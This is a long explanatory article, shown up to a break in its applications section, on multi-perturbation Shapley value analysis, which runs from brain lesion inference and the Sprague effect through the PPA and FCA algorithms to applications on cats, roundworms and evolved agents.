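# Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, from brain lesion studies to deep networks

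## Why one lesion at a time misleads, and what a Shapley value is

Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) measures how much each part of a system contributes to something the system does. An investigator damages the parts in many different combinations, records how well the system performs each time, and credits each part with the average amount it adds to performance. The method grew out of work around 2000 on simulated agents controlled by small artificial neural networks, and researchers later applied it to animal experiments and to stroke patients. Since 2022 they have returned to artificial networks, including far larger ones. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied it to networks ranging from small ones that recognise handwritten digits to a language model with 56 billion parameters.

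### Lesion inference

Neurologists have long worked out what a part of the brain does by studying people who have lost it. If an ability suffers after illness or deliberate damage to a part, they conclude that the part normally serves that ability. Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke reasoned this way about language in the 19th century. In a famous 20th-century case, the patient H.M. could barely form new memories after surgeons removed tissue from his medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Brenda Milner and her colleagues studied him, and the case led to the inference that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories.

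Such evidence is useful because it bears on causes. A brain scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not whether the task depends on it. A deficit after damage to the region suggests that it does. The review *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* cautions that evidence from patients is still only quasi-experimental, since a patient may have had small unnoticed strokes or cognitive problems before the lesion under study.

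In this field, a "lesion" is any removal or silencing of an element, whether by injury, by cooling a patch of brain, or by setting an artificial neuron's output to zero. An element is whatever part the investigator chooses to damage, such as a neuron, a connection, a brain region, or a tract of fibres. Single-lesion analysis ranks elements by the deficit that follows when each is lesioned alone.

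A deficit after one lesion proves little, because the damaged region may do something general that many tasks require. Researchers usually guard against this with a double dissociation, in which a lesion to one region disturbs reading, for example, but spares face recognition, while a lesion to another region does the reverse. They conventionally conclude that the two abilities are independent and that each belongs to its own region. But as Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) point out in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, this conclusion is still inferred from one lesion at a time. Nave, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond one-to-one mappings*, describe mapping symptoms onto lesions as a foundational approach, but criticize many recent versions, including some that use machine learning, for still assuming that each cognitive function sits in one brain structure.

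### Redundancy and the paradoxical lesion effect

Suppose that two regions are redundant, so that either can do a job alone. A lesion to one leaves performance intact, so single-lesion analysis gives both a score of zero, even though losing both would abolish the ability. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports a similar pattern in mice. The experimenters used laser light to silence two areas of motor cortex that control the forelimb, separately and together. Silencing one area during the delay before the animal's response had little effect on its ability to discriminate, and during the response, silencing both areas did more harm than silencing either alone. The experimenters could not tell whether the two areas duplicate each other or whether other parts of the brain compensated within moments. In either case, a single-lesion analysis would have underrated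 both areas.

The same gap matters in surgery. Before removing a tumour or epileptic tissue, surgeons stimulate points on the cortex, which briefly disrupts them, and spare any point where stimulation causes a symptom. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* explains that sparing that point does not guarantee the patient will avoid the symptom, because other sites may also produce it and the surgeon would need to know all of them.

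A second lesion can restore a function that the first one removed. Sprague (1966), in *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior*, removed the whole occipito-temporal cortex from one side of cats' brains. The cats went blind in the opposite half of the visual field, which the classical view held to be permanent because the cortex that processes vision was gone. But vision in the blind half returned when Sprague then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes and head, on the side opposite the cortical lesion.

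Sprague proposed that the colliculus on the damaged side could still guide behaviour but was inhibited by the colliculus on the other side. Cutting the commissure, the bundle of fibres between the two colliculi, also restored vision. Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague (1990), in *Ibotenic acid lesions of the lateral substantia nigra restore visual orientation behavior*, later revised part of this account. They reported that cutting fibres in the commissure that do not connect the two colliculi also restores orienting, as does damaging the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure. The phenomenon itself, in which a second lesion restores a function that a first lesion had disrupted, has held up. It is called the Sprague effect or, more generally, the paradoxical lesion effect.

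Someone who saw only the effect of the cortical lesion would conclude that the cortex is necessary for seeing in that half of the visual field, but the pair of lesions showed that a cat can see there without it. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, note that the literature documents a wide variety of other paradoxical effects, including people with nervous system damage outperforming healthy people on some task.

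Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, used a simulation to test the logic of inferring function from lesions. They damaged elements of a model of the connections between thalamus and cortex, tracked the drop in activity across the rest of the network, and applied each conventional type of inference to the results. With every type, including double dissociation, it was easy to assign functions to the wrong structures. Such errors arise partly because local damage has distant effects, which neurologists call diaschisis. The simulation shows that the inference is unsafe even when the data are clean, though it cannot show how often real studies make such errors.

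Doing more single lesions does not solve the problem. Fakhar and Hilgetag recount an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still boot. Some transistors turned out to be essential for only one game, even though transistors perform simple operations that are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording judged such results "grossly misleading". Their complaint goes beyond redundancy, because lesioning transistors in combination would better estimate how much each one matters for booting a game but would still not show what it computes.

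### From lesion patterns to a Shapley value

Zavaglia and colleagues conclude that we would need the scores for all combinations of intact and injured regions to know what each region contributes. Those scores then have to be reduced to one number per region. MSA does this with a method from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley developed in the early 1950s to divide a group's winnings among players who contribute unequally.

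A coalition S is the set of elements left intact in one lesion pattern. The value function v(S) is the system's performance when only the elements in S are intact, so v(all) is healthy performance and v(none) is performance with every element lesioned. The marginal contribution of an element i to a coalition S is v(S with i) minus v(S), the change in performance when i joins S.

Suppose a system has three elements, A, B and C. Performance is 100 if C is intact and at least one of A and B is intact; otherwise it is 0. A and B are therefore redundant with each other, and C is indispensable. Of the eight possible lesion patterns, the three that leave A and C, B and C, or all three elements intact score 100, and the other five score 0. Lesioning A or B alone causes no deficit, while lesioning C alone causes a deficit of 100. Someone relying on these single lesions would conclude that both A and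 B can be removed, but removing both reduces performance to 0.

Imagine instead that all three elements are out of action and that someone repairs them one by one, noting how much performance rises at each step. There are six possible orders:

| Order of repair | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
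| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

The bottom row holds the Shapley values. A and B now get some credit, because each of them completes the system in one order out of six. C gets less than 100, because C achieves nothing until A or B is there. For a system of N elements the general formula is

Shapley value of i = (1/N!) × Σ [v(P with i) − v(P)]

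where the sum runs over all N! orderings of the elements, and P is the set of elements that come before i in the ordering. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. One of the games in that paper has the same structure as the A, B, C system. Two traders each own a right glove, a third owns a left glove, and a pair sells for a dollar. Each right glove is worth about 17 cents and the left glove about 67.

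Averaging an element's marginal contribution over orderings differs from averaging it over all the coalitions the element might join. Acharya and de Raaij (2026) explain in *Feature Attribution* that averaging over orderings gives every coalition size equal weight, whereas a plain average over coalitions in a large system depends almost entirely on medium-sized coalitions. The plain averages also don't add up to the system's performance. In the A, B, C system they are 25, 25 and 75, which total 125, while the system's performance is 100.

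### The four axioms

The formal case for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies four conditions at once. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, set them out for games in general. In terms of lesions they are:

- Efficiency: the values of all the elements sum to v(all) minus v(none).
- Symmetry: two elements that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
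- Null player: an element that never changes performance, whatever else is intact, gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, an element's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two.

Shapley values sum to v(all) − v(none), a property called efficiency. Whatever the order of repairs, performance starts at v(none) and ends at v(all), so the changes from each repair add up to the difference, and averaging over orderings preserves that sum. Game theorists usually set v(none) to zero, as Rozemberczki and colleagues do, so the values sum to v(all). Lesion studies cannot assume that v(none) is zero; for example, a digit classifier with every neuron silenced will still get about one digit in ten right by luck.

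Sprague's cats show the problem more starkly. An idealised version of the experiment has two elements, the visual cortex on one side and the colliculus on the other, and scores vision in the affected half of the field as either 100 or 0. Vision is 100 with both intact, 0 with only the colliculus intact, and 100 with neither. We assume it is also 100 with only the cortex intact. Starting with neither, if the cortex is restored first, vision stays at 100 throughout. If the colliculus is restored first, vision drops to 0, and restoring the cortex then returns it to 100. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 50 for the cortex and −50 for the colliculus, which sum to zero, the difference between v(all) and v(none). The negative value means that the colliculus hinders performance on average. A lesion to the colliculus alone would not have shown this, because under these assumptions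 removing it from an intact cat makes no difference.

Symmetry and the null player condition are hard to dispute. Additivity is less obvious, and Acharya and de Raaij concede that a reasonable rule might violate it. But it is convenient in clinical work, where scores are often sums. The stroke scale that Zavaglia and colleagues analysed adds up 11 items, such as arm movement and language, so a region's value for the total deficit is the sum of its values for the items.

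Axioms about dividing money fairly may not be the right ones for explaining a system. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) calls their relevance debatable for the related problem of crediting the inputs of a machine-learning model, and points to two broader families of rules, the Weber and Harsanyi sets, that also satisfy efficiency. The same concern applies to lesions. Strokes do not damage regions in random order, and giving all orderings equal weight is a convention, though a sensible one when there is no known reason to favor some orderings over others.

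### What the average hides, and what it costs

A Shapley value averages an element's contributions across many situations, so it can hide how much they differ. In the A, B, C system, A's value of 16.7 is the average of five zeros and one 100, and there is no coalition to which A adds 16.7. Opposite arrangements can also produce equal values. In a system of two elements that performs at 100 when intact and at 0 with both lesioned, each element has a Shapley value of 50 whether either one alone suffices or both are needed. Single lesions distinguish these cases, because they cause no deficit when either element suffices and a total deficit when both are needed. To distinguish them, MSA needs a further quantity, the interaction term, which compares what two elements contribute jointly with what each contributes when the other is lesioned.

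The values also depend on what counts as a lesion. Acharya and de Raaij point out that one can remove an input from a model by replacing it with a fixed baseline or with values drawn from real data, and that each choice defines a slightly different game with different Shapley values. Investigators face the same choice with an artificial neuron, since they can set its output to zero or hold it at its average.

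An exact calculation requires the score of every lesion pattern, and N elements have 2^N patterns. That means 8 scores for three elements, 256 for the eight brain regions per hemisphere that Zavaglia and colleagues studied, more than a million for twenty elements, and about 10^77 for the 256 expert subnetworks in the language model that Dixit and colleagues examined. The number of orderings grows even faster, but this matters less because all the orderings use the same 2^N scores, and a random sample of orderings can give a good estimate.

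In an artificial network, an investigator can make any lesion pattern, limited only by computing time. In an animal, each new pattern requires another experiment, and in patients, investigators can study only the patterns that strokes happen to produce. In brain studies, investigators therefore have to predict most of the scores in the table.

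## Predicting the effect of many lesions, 2000 to 2003

Researchers were already predicting the scores of untested lesion patterns before anyone applied the Shapley value to lesions. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin (2000), in *Who Does What?*, devised a procedure for it because they wanted to help settle an old dispute about brains. One side holds that computation is distributed, meaning that it emerges from the interaction of many simple elements. The other side holds that it is local, so that a single neuron can represent one concept or carry out one specific computation. (The stock example is a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother.)

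Aharonov-Barki and colleagues noted that the two sides had no common definition of these terms. They proposed to quantify each neuron's contribution to a task and then measure how unequal the contributions are. A task is fully local if one neuron accounts for everything and fully distributed if all neurons contribute equally. Most tasks will fall in between.

### The Performance Prediction Algorithm

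Their Performance Prediction Algorithm (PPA) needs the results of only some of the possible lesion experiments. Each experiment on a network of N neurons gives a vector m and a score p. The vector has N entries, 1 for each intact neuron and 0 for each lesioned one, so it represents the coalition S. The score is the network's performance under that lesion divided by its performance when intact, or v(S)/v(all).

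The algorithm assigns each neuron a contribution, and c is the vector of these contributions. It then models performance as

p ≈ f(m·c)

where m·c is the sum of the contributions of the intact neurons, and f is a smooth function that never decreases as that sum grows. The contributions can be negative, but their absolute values must sum to 1. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues define the correct c and f as the pair that minimises the average squared error over all 2^N lesion patterns:

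E = (1/2^N) × Σ [f(m·c) − p]²

The function f allows for redundancy. Suppose a network has three interchangeable neurons, any one of which is enough for full performance. Each neuron can then have a contribution of 1/3, with f rising from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1/3 and staying flat after that. Lesioning one neuron lowers the sum from 1 to 2/3, where f is still 1, so there is no deficit even though the neuron has a contribution of 1/3.

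It is hard to find f and c together but fairly easy to find either one when the other is fixed, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Start with random contributions, unless there is a reason to prefer others.
2. Hold c fixed and find f. The algorithm sorts the tested patterns by m·c and fits the closest curve that never falls, a technique called isotonic regression. If patterns with sums of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the last two are out of order, and the regression replaces both with their average, 0.5. A smoothing spline then turns the resulting steps into a smooth curve.
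3. Hold f fixed and find c. The algorithm trains a perceptron, a very simple network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a function. Here the inputs are the entries of m, the weights are c, the function is f, and the target output is p. After training, the algorithm rescales the weights so that their absolute values again sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on the tested patterns stops changing or the algorithm reaches a set number of rounds.

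### Measuring localisation and specialisation

For a network that performs several tasks, the researchers run the algorithm once per task and collect the results in a contribution matrix, with a row for each neuron and a column for each task. The localisation of a task is the standard deviation of its column divided by the largest standard deviation possible:

L = std(column) / √((N − 1)/N²)

L is 0 when all neurons contribute equally, which neuroscientists call equipotentiality, and 1 when a single neuron contributes everything. In a network of ten neurons, L is 0.67 when two neurons share a task equally and the rest contribute nothing. It is 0.51 when three neurons share the task equally and 0.33 when five do.

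A neuron's specialisation is the corresponding figure for its row. With P tasks, it is the standard deviation of the row's absolute values divided by √((P − 1)/P²). Aharonov-Barki and colleagues say that a neuron scores 0 if it contributes equally to all tasks and 1 if it takes part in only one. With this formula, however, a neuron scores 1 only if it is also the sole contributor to that task. A neuron that supplies a fifth of one task and nothing to any other scores 0.2, so the index reflects both how specialised a neuron is and how important it is.

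The localisation index, L, can be misleading when some contributions are negative. If one of two neurons contributes 0.5 and the other −0.5, L is 1, the same score as for a task that depends on one neuron alone, even though both neurons affect performance. L uses the standard deviation to measure how unevenly contributions are spread, but there are other ways to measure this. In 2025, researchers working on deep networks used an index based on entropy.

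### A network built to mislead

To test the algorithm, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first built a ten-neuron network with features they expected simpler methods to handle poorly. Neurons 1 to 6 were active by default, and they defined performance as the activity of neuron 10. Some neurons were redundant, neuron 10 fed back into the network, and neuron 8 could respond to its inputs only if neurons 2 and 3 were both on.

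They compared three ways of ranking the neurons. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave a high score to neuron 9, which had no influence on performance. Single lesions missed neurons 4, 5 and 6, which were redundant. PPA gave appropriate credit to every neuron, including a small amount to neuron 10 for its feedback.

PPA did this from 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion patterns. The researchers chose light patterns, in which each neuron had at most a 20% chance of being lesioned, and heavy ones, in which the chance was above 90%. The algorithm converged after ten rounds. On 230 test patterns that ranged from no damage to total damage, its predictions correlated with actual performance at 0.9978. Since the researchers had designed the network themselves, they could also check the contributions.

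### Evolved agents

A harder test used evolved networks instead of designed ones. In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999) had used simulated evolution to produce agents that search for food. Each agent lived for 150 time steps on a walled grid. Poison was scattered over the whole grid, while food appeared only in a zone in one corner. At each step the agent could move forward, turn, or try to eat. Its fitness was the food it ate minus the poison it ate, divided by the amount of food available.

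The agents could detect whether something lay in their own cell or in the three cells ahead, but they could tell food from poison only when standing on it. Some also had a position sensor that gave their coordinates. A small recurrent neural network controlled each agent. Its neurons fed back into one another, and evolution set the strengths of their connections. Populations of 100 agents evolved for 10,000 to 30,000 generations.

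Successful agents explored outside the food zone, mostly in straight lines, and grazed inside it, turning aside to examine whatever was nearby. In every successful agent, at least one "command neuron" controlled the switch between the two behaviours. Holding this neuron active made the agent explore wherever it was, and holding it silent made the agent graze.

In agents with a position sensor, the command neuron responded to location. When the researchers moved the food zone, these agents kept grazing in the old place and their performance fell almost to zero. Agents without a position sensor had evolved a short-term memory. Their command neuron stopped firing after they ate and became more likely to fire as time passed without food, so they adapted when the zone moved.

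This earlier work gave Aharonov-Barki and colleagues something to compare PPA with. They applied the algorithm to three evolved networks and tested its predictions for each on 100 lesion patterns of mixed severity:

| Evolved network | Correlation of predicted and actual performance | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| With position sensor, 10 neurons | 0.9999 | 0.56 |
| Dependent on motor feedback, 10 neurons | 0.9922 | 0.35 |
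| Dependent on motor feedback, about 20 neurons | 0.9967 | 0.47 |

The command neuron had a high contribution in all three agents. The motor neurons had contributions near zero in the agent with a position sensor, but mattered in the two agents whose memory relied on motor feedback. Their contributions could be near zero even though they move the agent, because the researchers lesioned output neurons by cutting their signals to the rest of the network but not to the motors. The contributions therefore measure only what these neurons add to the computation.

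The localisation values for these tasks fall well between the two extremes of the old dispute. In a ten-neuron network, two or three equal contributors would produce a value of 0.56, and about five would produce 0.35. In the larger network, about four would produce 0.47. The researchers considered the values consistent with what they already knew about the networks, but three networks are too few to show how localisation depends on an agent's senses.

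The correlations are very high, but they make the test look harder than it was. When damage ranges from none to total, even a rough model can separate the extremes, which by itself raises the correlation.

### Functional contribution analysis

The successor to PPA was functional contribution analysis (FCA), which the group presented in full in 2003. Like PPA, it defines an element's contribution as the value that best predicts the effects of multiple lesions. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) examined FCA thoroughly on evolved agents. They found that the contributions were stable and that its predictions were significantly better than those based on single lesions. They also applied it to individual connections and identified the main functional "backbone" of a network.

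Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, credited the method's accuracy mainly to its non-linear function f, but reported that one contribution per neuron was not enough to describe more complex evolved networks accurately. Accurate prediction also required contributions for certain combinations of neurons. Ruppin took this as evidence that dividing a task among distinct regions, as neuroscience traditionally does, is "a gross oversimplification".

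This can happen even in a system of two redundant pairs. Suppose that a task requires A or B to be intact, and also C or D. The task succeeds with only A and C intact, or only B and D, and fails with only A and B, or only C and D. For f to separate successes from failures, the contributions of A and C must sum to more than those of A and B, so C must contribute more than B. The contributions of B and D must also sum to more than those of C and D, so B must contribute more than C. These conditions contradict each other, so no choice of c and f can fit this system. The Shapley value can still be computed, and it gives each element a quarter of the performance.

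### Why a good fit was not enough

The model also assumes, as Aharonov-Barki and colleagues state in a footnote, that performance falls as more important elements are lesioned. A lesion can still improve performance if the element's contribution is negative, because the element lowers the sum when it is intact. The model can fit the idealised version of Sprague's cats, with a contribution of 0.5 for the cortex and −0.5 for the colliculus.

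What the model cannot represent is an element that helps in some circumstances and hinders in others. Imagine an agent with one neuron that steers left and another that steers right. It travels straight if both are intact or both are lesioned, but goes in circles if only one is intact. Each neuron is then harmful without the other and useful with it, while the sign of its contribution allows only one of the two. (The Shapley value of each neuron here is zero, which is well defined but hides the same fact; the interaction term would reveal it.)

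A more basic problem is that even a perfect fit may not determine the contributions. Take the earlier system of three elements, which works if C is intact along with A or B. Any contributions will fit it perfectly if every working pattern has a higher sum than every failing one, because f can then rise from 0 to 1 in the gap. Here are three sets that do:

| Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Contribution of C | Highest sum that fails | Lowest sum that works | Localisation |
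|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

All three predict every lesion pattern without error, but the second gives B four times the contribution of A, although the two are interchangeable, and the localisation of the task ranges from 0.25 to 0.85. The starting values and the smoothing then determine which answer the algorithm returns. All-or-nothing performance is the worst case, because graded scores constrain the contributions much more tightly. This may be why FCA gave stable results on the evolved agents, but the definition does not guarantee a single answer.

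Members of the group later made this criticism themselves. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005), Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, including Meilijson and Ruppin, cite FCA as an example of an error-minimising approach. They judge game theory "more adequate" for measuring contributions because it rests on axioms and gives a unique answer. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues had already introduced MSA to overcome the shortcomings of earlier methods in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004), and the group returned to evolved agents, using MSA, in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006). When some lesion patterns are missing, MSA still needs a predictor, but only to fill in their scores, and the Shapley formula defines the contributions.

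## The Shapley value replaces the fitted model, 2004 to 2006

PPA and FCA found contributions by fitting a model to the effects of lesions. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank, Hilgetag, Meilijson and Ruppin instead defined an element's contribution as its Shapley value in a game where the elements are the players and v(S) is the score of coalition S. An investigator needs to estimate this value only when scores are missing or too numerous to collect.

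Very different sets of contributions had fitted the A, B, C system equally well, but it has only one set of Shapley values, which gives a localisation of 0.50. On a small system, an investigator can now also compute the exact Shapley values and measure the error of an estimate.

### Full, predicted and estimated values

The simplest variant uses the score of every lesion pattern. Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin (2006), in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, call it the basic MSA. After scoring all 2^N patterns, the investigator takes each coalition S that lacks element i, finds how much performance changes when i joins it, and adds up the changes with these weights:

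Shapley value of i = Σ [|S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of elements in S, and the weight is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, so the result is the same as averaging over orderings. In the A, B, C system, A makes a difference only when it joins C alone. That coalition has a weight of 1! × 1!/3!, or 1/6, so A's value is 100/6, or about 16.7.

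Predicted MSA is for data sets with gaps. The investigator trains a predictor on the patterns that someone has tested, uses it to fill in the other scores, and puts the completed table through the same formula. Kaufman and colleagues used projection pursuit regression, which models performance as

p ≈ f₁(m·w₁) + f₂(m·w₂) + …

where m is the list of 1s and 0s that describes a lesion pattern, each w is a set of weights, and each f is a smooth curve. PPA had a single term of this kind, with a curve that could never fall, and its weights were the contributions. In predicted MSA nobody interprets the weights. Two predictors with quite different weights lead to the same contributions if they fill in the same scores.

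To check a predictor, Kaufman and colleagues left out each tested pattern in turn, trained on the others, and compared the prediction with the score they had left out. They argue that the contributions are more accurate than the individual predictions, because each contribution averages over many predictions and the errors tend to cancel. This holds if the predictor is unbiased, which is a demanding condition in animal work. Kaufman and colleagues say that the method still had to adapt, above all, to the limited depth of biological experiments, which damage only a few elements at once. A predictor trained mostly on light damage may misjudge heavy damage in the same direction every time, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

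The weights make this worse. In a system of eight elements, the score with only element i intact has a weight of 1/8 in i's value, while the score of any one pattern that leaves i and three others intact has a weight of 1/280. Slight errors in many of these middle patterns therefore have little effect on i's value, but an error in the score of an animal with only i working changes it 35 times as much as an equal error in one of them.

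Estimated MSA deals with systems that have too many patterns to score, even though any single pattern is easy to produce:

1. Draw an ordering of the elements at random, with all N! orderings equally likely.
2. Lesion everything, then restore the elements one at a time in that order, scoring the system after each step.
3. Credit each element with the change in performance at its own step.
4. Repeat with new orderings and average each element's credits.

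The estimate is unbiased because the Shapley value is by definition the mean over all orderings, and the mean of a random sample equals that value on average. Its typical error is σ/√m, where m is the number of orderings sampled and σ is the standard deviation of the element's marginal contribution across orderings. In the A, B, C system, A adds 100 in one of the six orderings and nothing in the others, so σ is about 37. The typical error is therefore about 3.7 with 100 sampled orderings and 0.37 with 10,000.

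Sampling orderings is slow, but it makes large systems possible to analyze. A thousand orderings of a 100-element network require about 100,000 scores, while the full table has about 10^30. The method needs lesion patterns on demand, so it can't be used by itself on an archive of old animal experiments, because the sampled orderings would include lesions that nobody made.

Cohen, Dror and Ruppin (2005), in *Feature Selection Based on the Shapley Value*, credit this estimator to the founding paper but use it to choose the inputs for a classifier. The elements are input variables, and v(S) is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the variables in S alone. Some of their data sets had 10,000 or 20,000 variables, so they sampled orderings of only 3 to 20 variables. The results are not Shapley values, because they ignore what a variable adds to large coalitions, and Cohen and colleagues describe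 this use as heuristic.

On medical records of heart arrhythmia with 278 variables, repeatedly discarding the least useful ones left 21 variables and gave an accuracy of 84%, compared with about 75% for an earlier algorithm. These results need to be interpreted differently from those of a lesion study because Cohen and colleagues trained a new classifier for each coalition, and it could make up for missing variables in a way that a network damaged after training cannot.

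### The interaction term

For pairs of elements, MSA adds the interaction term, which Kaufman and colleagues define from three Shapley values. One is the value of i and j when the investigator treats them as a single element that is either wholly intact or wholly lesioned. Another is the value of i in the system that remains when j is permanently lesioned, and the last is the value of j when i is permanently lesioned. The formula is

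I(i, j) = value of i and j jointly − value of i without j − value of j without i

In the A, B, C system it works out as follows:

| Pair | Joint value | First without second | Second without first | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| A and C | 100 | 0 | 50 | +50 |

If A and B are joined into one element, that element and C are both required for the task, so each gets 50 of the 100. If B is removed instead, A and C are both required, and A gets 50. Likewise, B gets 50 if A is removed. The joined pair is worth 50 less than the sum of A's and B's separate values, so A and B are redundant. If A and C are joined, they can do the task without B, so they get all 100. A gets 0 when C is removed, while C gets 50 when A is removed because it can still work with B. The joined pair is worth 50 more than the sum of these two values, so A and C are synergistic.

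Equivalently, and perhaps more intuitively, the interaction term is what i contributes on average when j is intact, minus what it contributes when j is lesioned. A contributes 50 when B is lesioned and nothing when B is intact. It also contributes 50 when C is intact and nothing when C is lesioned. Kaufman and colleagues call the kind of dependence A has on C "epistatic", a term from genetics for cases where one element has to be intact before another can contribute anything.

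In the two-element systems that Shapley values alone could not tell apart, the interaction is −100 when either element is enough and +100 when both are needed. In the system on which FCA failed, where a task needs either A or B and also either C or D, the interaction is −67 between A and B but +33 between A and C, which reveals the two redundant pairs.

These quantities also show a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second lesion undoes the harm done by the first. One element contributes positively while the other is intact, and the other contributes negatively once the first is lesioned. In the idealised version of Sprague's cats, vision in the affected half of the field fails only when the cortex is lesioned and the opposite colliculus is intact. The cortex therefore contributes 100 when the colliculus is intact and 0 when it is lesioned, and the colliculus contributes 0 when the cortex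 is intact and −100 when the cortex is lesioned. The interaction term is +100.

The cortex matters here only because it offsets the colliculus, which isn't cooperation in any ordinary sense, so "synergy" is a slightly awkward name for this. The sign of the interaction term shows whether one element raises or lowers the other's contribution. To explain why, an investigator has to look at the separate values behind it.

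### Lampreys and cats

The applications of these years differed greatly in how many of the scores anyone had measured:

| System | Elements | Score | Patterns tested | Source of the other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat brain | 4 regions | Orienting to the left visual field | Some of 16 | Prediction |
| Yeast | 5 genes | Survival after ultraviolet light | 21 of 32 | Prediction |
| Roundworm | 8 pairs of neurons | Movement towards a chemical | 31 of 256 | Prediction |
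| Evolved agents | 10 neurons | Food found and eaten | All 1,024 | Not needed |
| Evolved agents | 100 connections | Food eaten per arrival at food | A sample of about 10^30 | Not needed, because the values came from the sample |

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues tried MSA on two systems in the founding paper. The first was a computer model of the neural circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish. A simulation is convenient because an investigator can run any lesion pattern the method requires. The second was the cat brain, using data from experiments in which researchers cooled parts of it in living cats. Cooling silences a region until it warms up again, so one cat can provide scores for several lesion patterns as well as for the intact brain.

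Keinan, Kaufman, Sachs and colleagues (2004), in *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis*, analyzed experiments that used permanent lesions and cooling to study how cats direct their attention in space. These included Sprague's and a series by Stephen Lomber, Bertram Payne and colleagues, who had found that deactivating both sides of the brain could reverse a deficit caused by deactivating one. The method was meant to handle paradoxical effects like this.

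Zavaglia and Hilgetag analyzed the cat data more fully in *Causal functional contributions and interactions in the attention network of the brain* (2016). Their four elements were the posterior parietal cortex and the superior colliculus on each side. Deactivating either region on one side causes severe neglect, in which the cat fails to respond to things in the opposite half of its visual field. Deactivating a structure in the other hemisphere as well reverses the neglect.

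For orienting to the left, the right parietal cortex and right colliculus contributed most positively, while the left regions contributed negatively, which damage to the left side alone would not suggest. Zavaglia and Hilgetag interpret the negative values to mean that disturbing a left region could cancel the effect of damage on the right, or even improve normal performance. Interactions were redundant between the two regions within a hemisphere and synergistic between hemispheres, which matches the positive interaction in the idealised two-element version.

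Since some of the 16 scores were predictions, the researchers also tested how much the results depended on particular scores. The contributions changed when a score moved to a different category, but hardly changed when it moved slightly within one. This is what the formula would lead one to expect. With four regions, the score of a pattern that leaves two intact enters every region's value with a weight of 1/12, so an error of 10 points shifts each value by less than 1. If the experimenters or the predictor score a cat as orienting normally when it would show complete neglect, each value shifts by about 8. For a pattern that leaves only one region intact, the same mistake shifts that region's value by 25. An investigator who can run one more experiment should probably test a pattern with only one region intact, if the animal can tolerate it.

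The Shapley values also depend on which behaviour was scored. Lomber and Payne (2001), in *Task-specific reversal of visual hemineglect following bilateral reversible deactivation*, found that cooling the parietal cortex on both sides reverses neglect in some tasks but not others. A region's contribution to orienting can therefore be quite different from its contribution to another visual task.

The Shapley values also do not explain how one hemisphere inhibits the other. To study this, Zavaglia and Hilgetag built a network model from the known anatomical connections between the cortex and the midbrain. The model reproduced the orienting behaviour, and they compared its structure with the interactions found with MSA.

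### Worms and yeast

Kaufman and colleagues also applied the method to a much smaller nervous system, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Cornelia Bargmann and Robert Horvitz had published experiments in which they killed sensory neurons with a laser and tested whether the worm could still find its way to a chemical. The worm started on a plate with an attractant on one side and a control spot on the other. Its score was the number of times it reached the peak of the attractant minus the number of times it reached the control spot. Kaufman and colleagues analysed eight pairs of neurons and four attractants (serotonin, chlorine, biotin and cyclic AMP), treating each pair of neurons as one element.

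A pair called ASE was the most important for all four chemicals, as Bargmann and Horvitz had already concluded. The analysis also quantified the contributions of the other pairs. Contributions were more evenly spread for serotonin than for the other chemicals. The ASH pair had a negative contribution, meaning that worms reached the attractant more successfully on average without it. Later experiments, in which Bargmann also took part, explain this by showing that ASH helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals.

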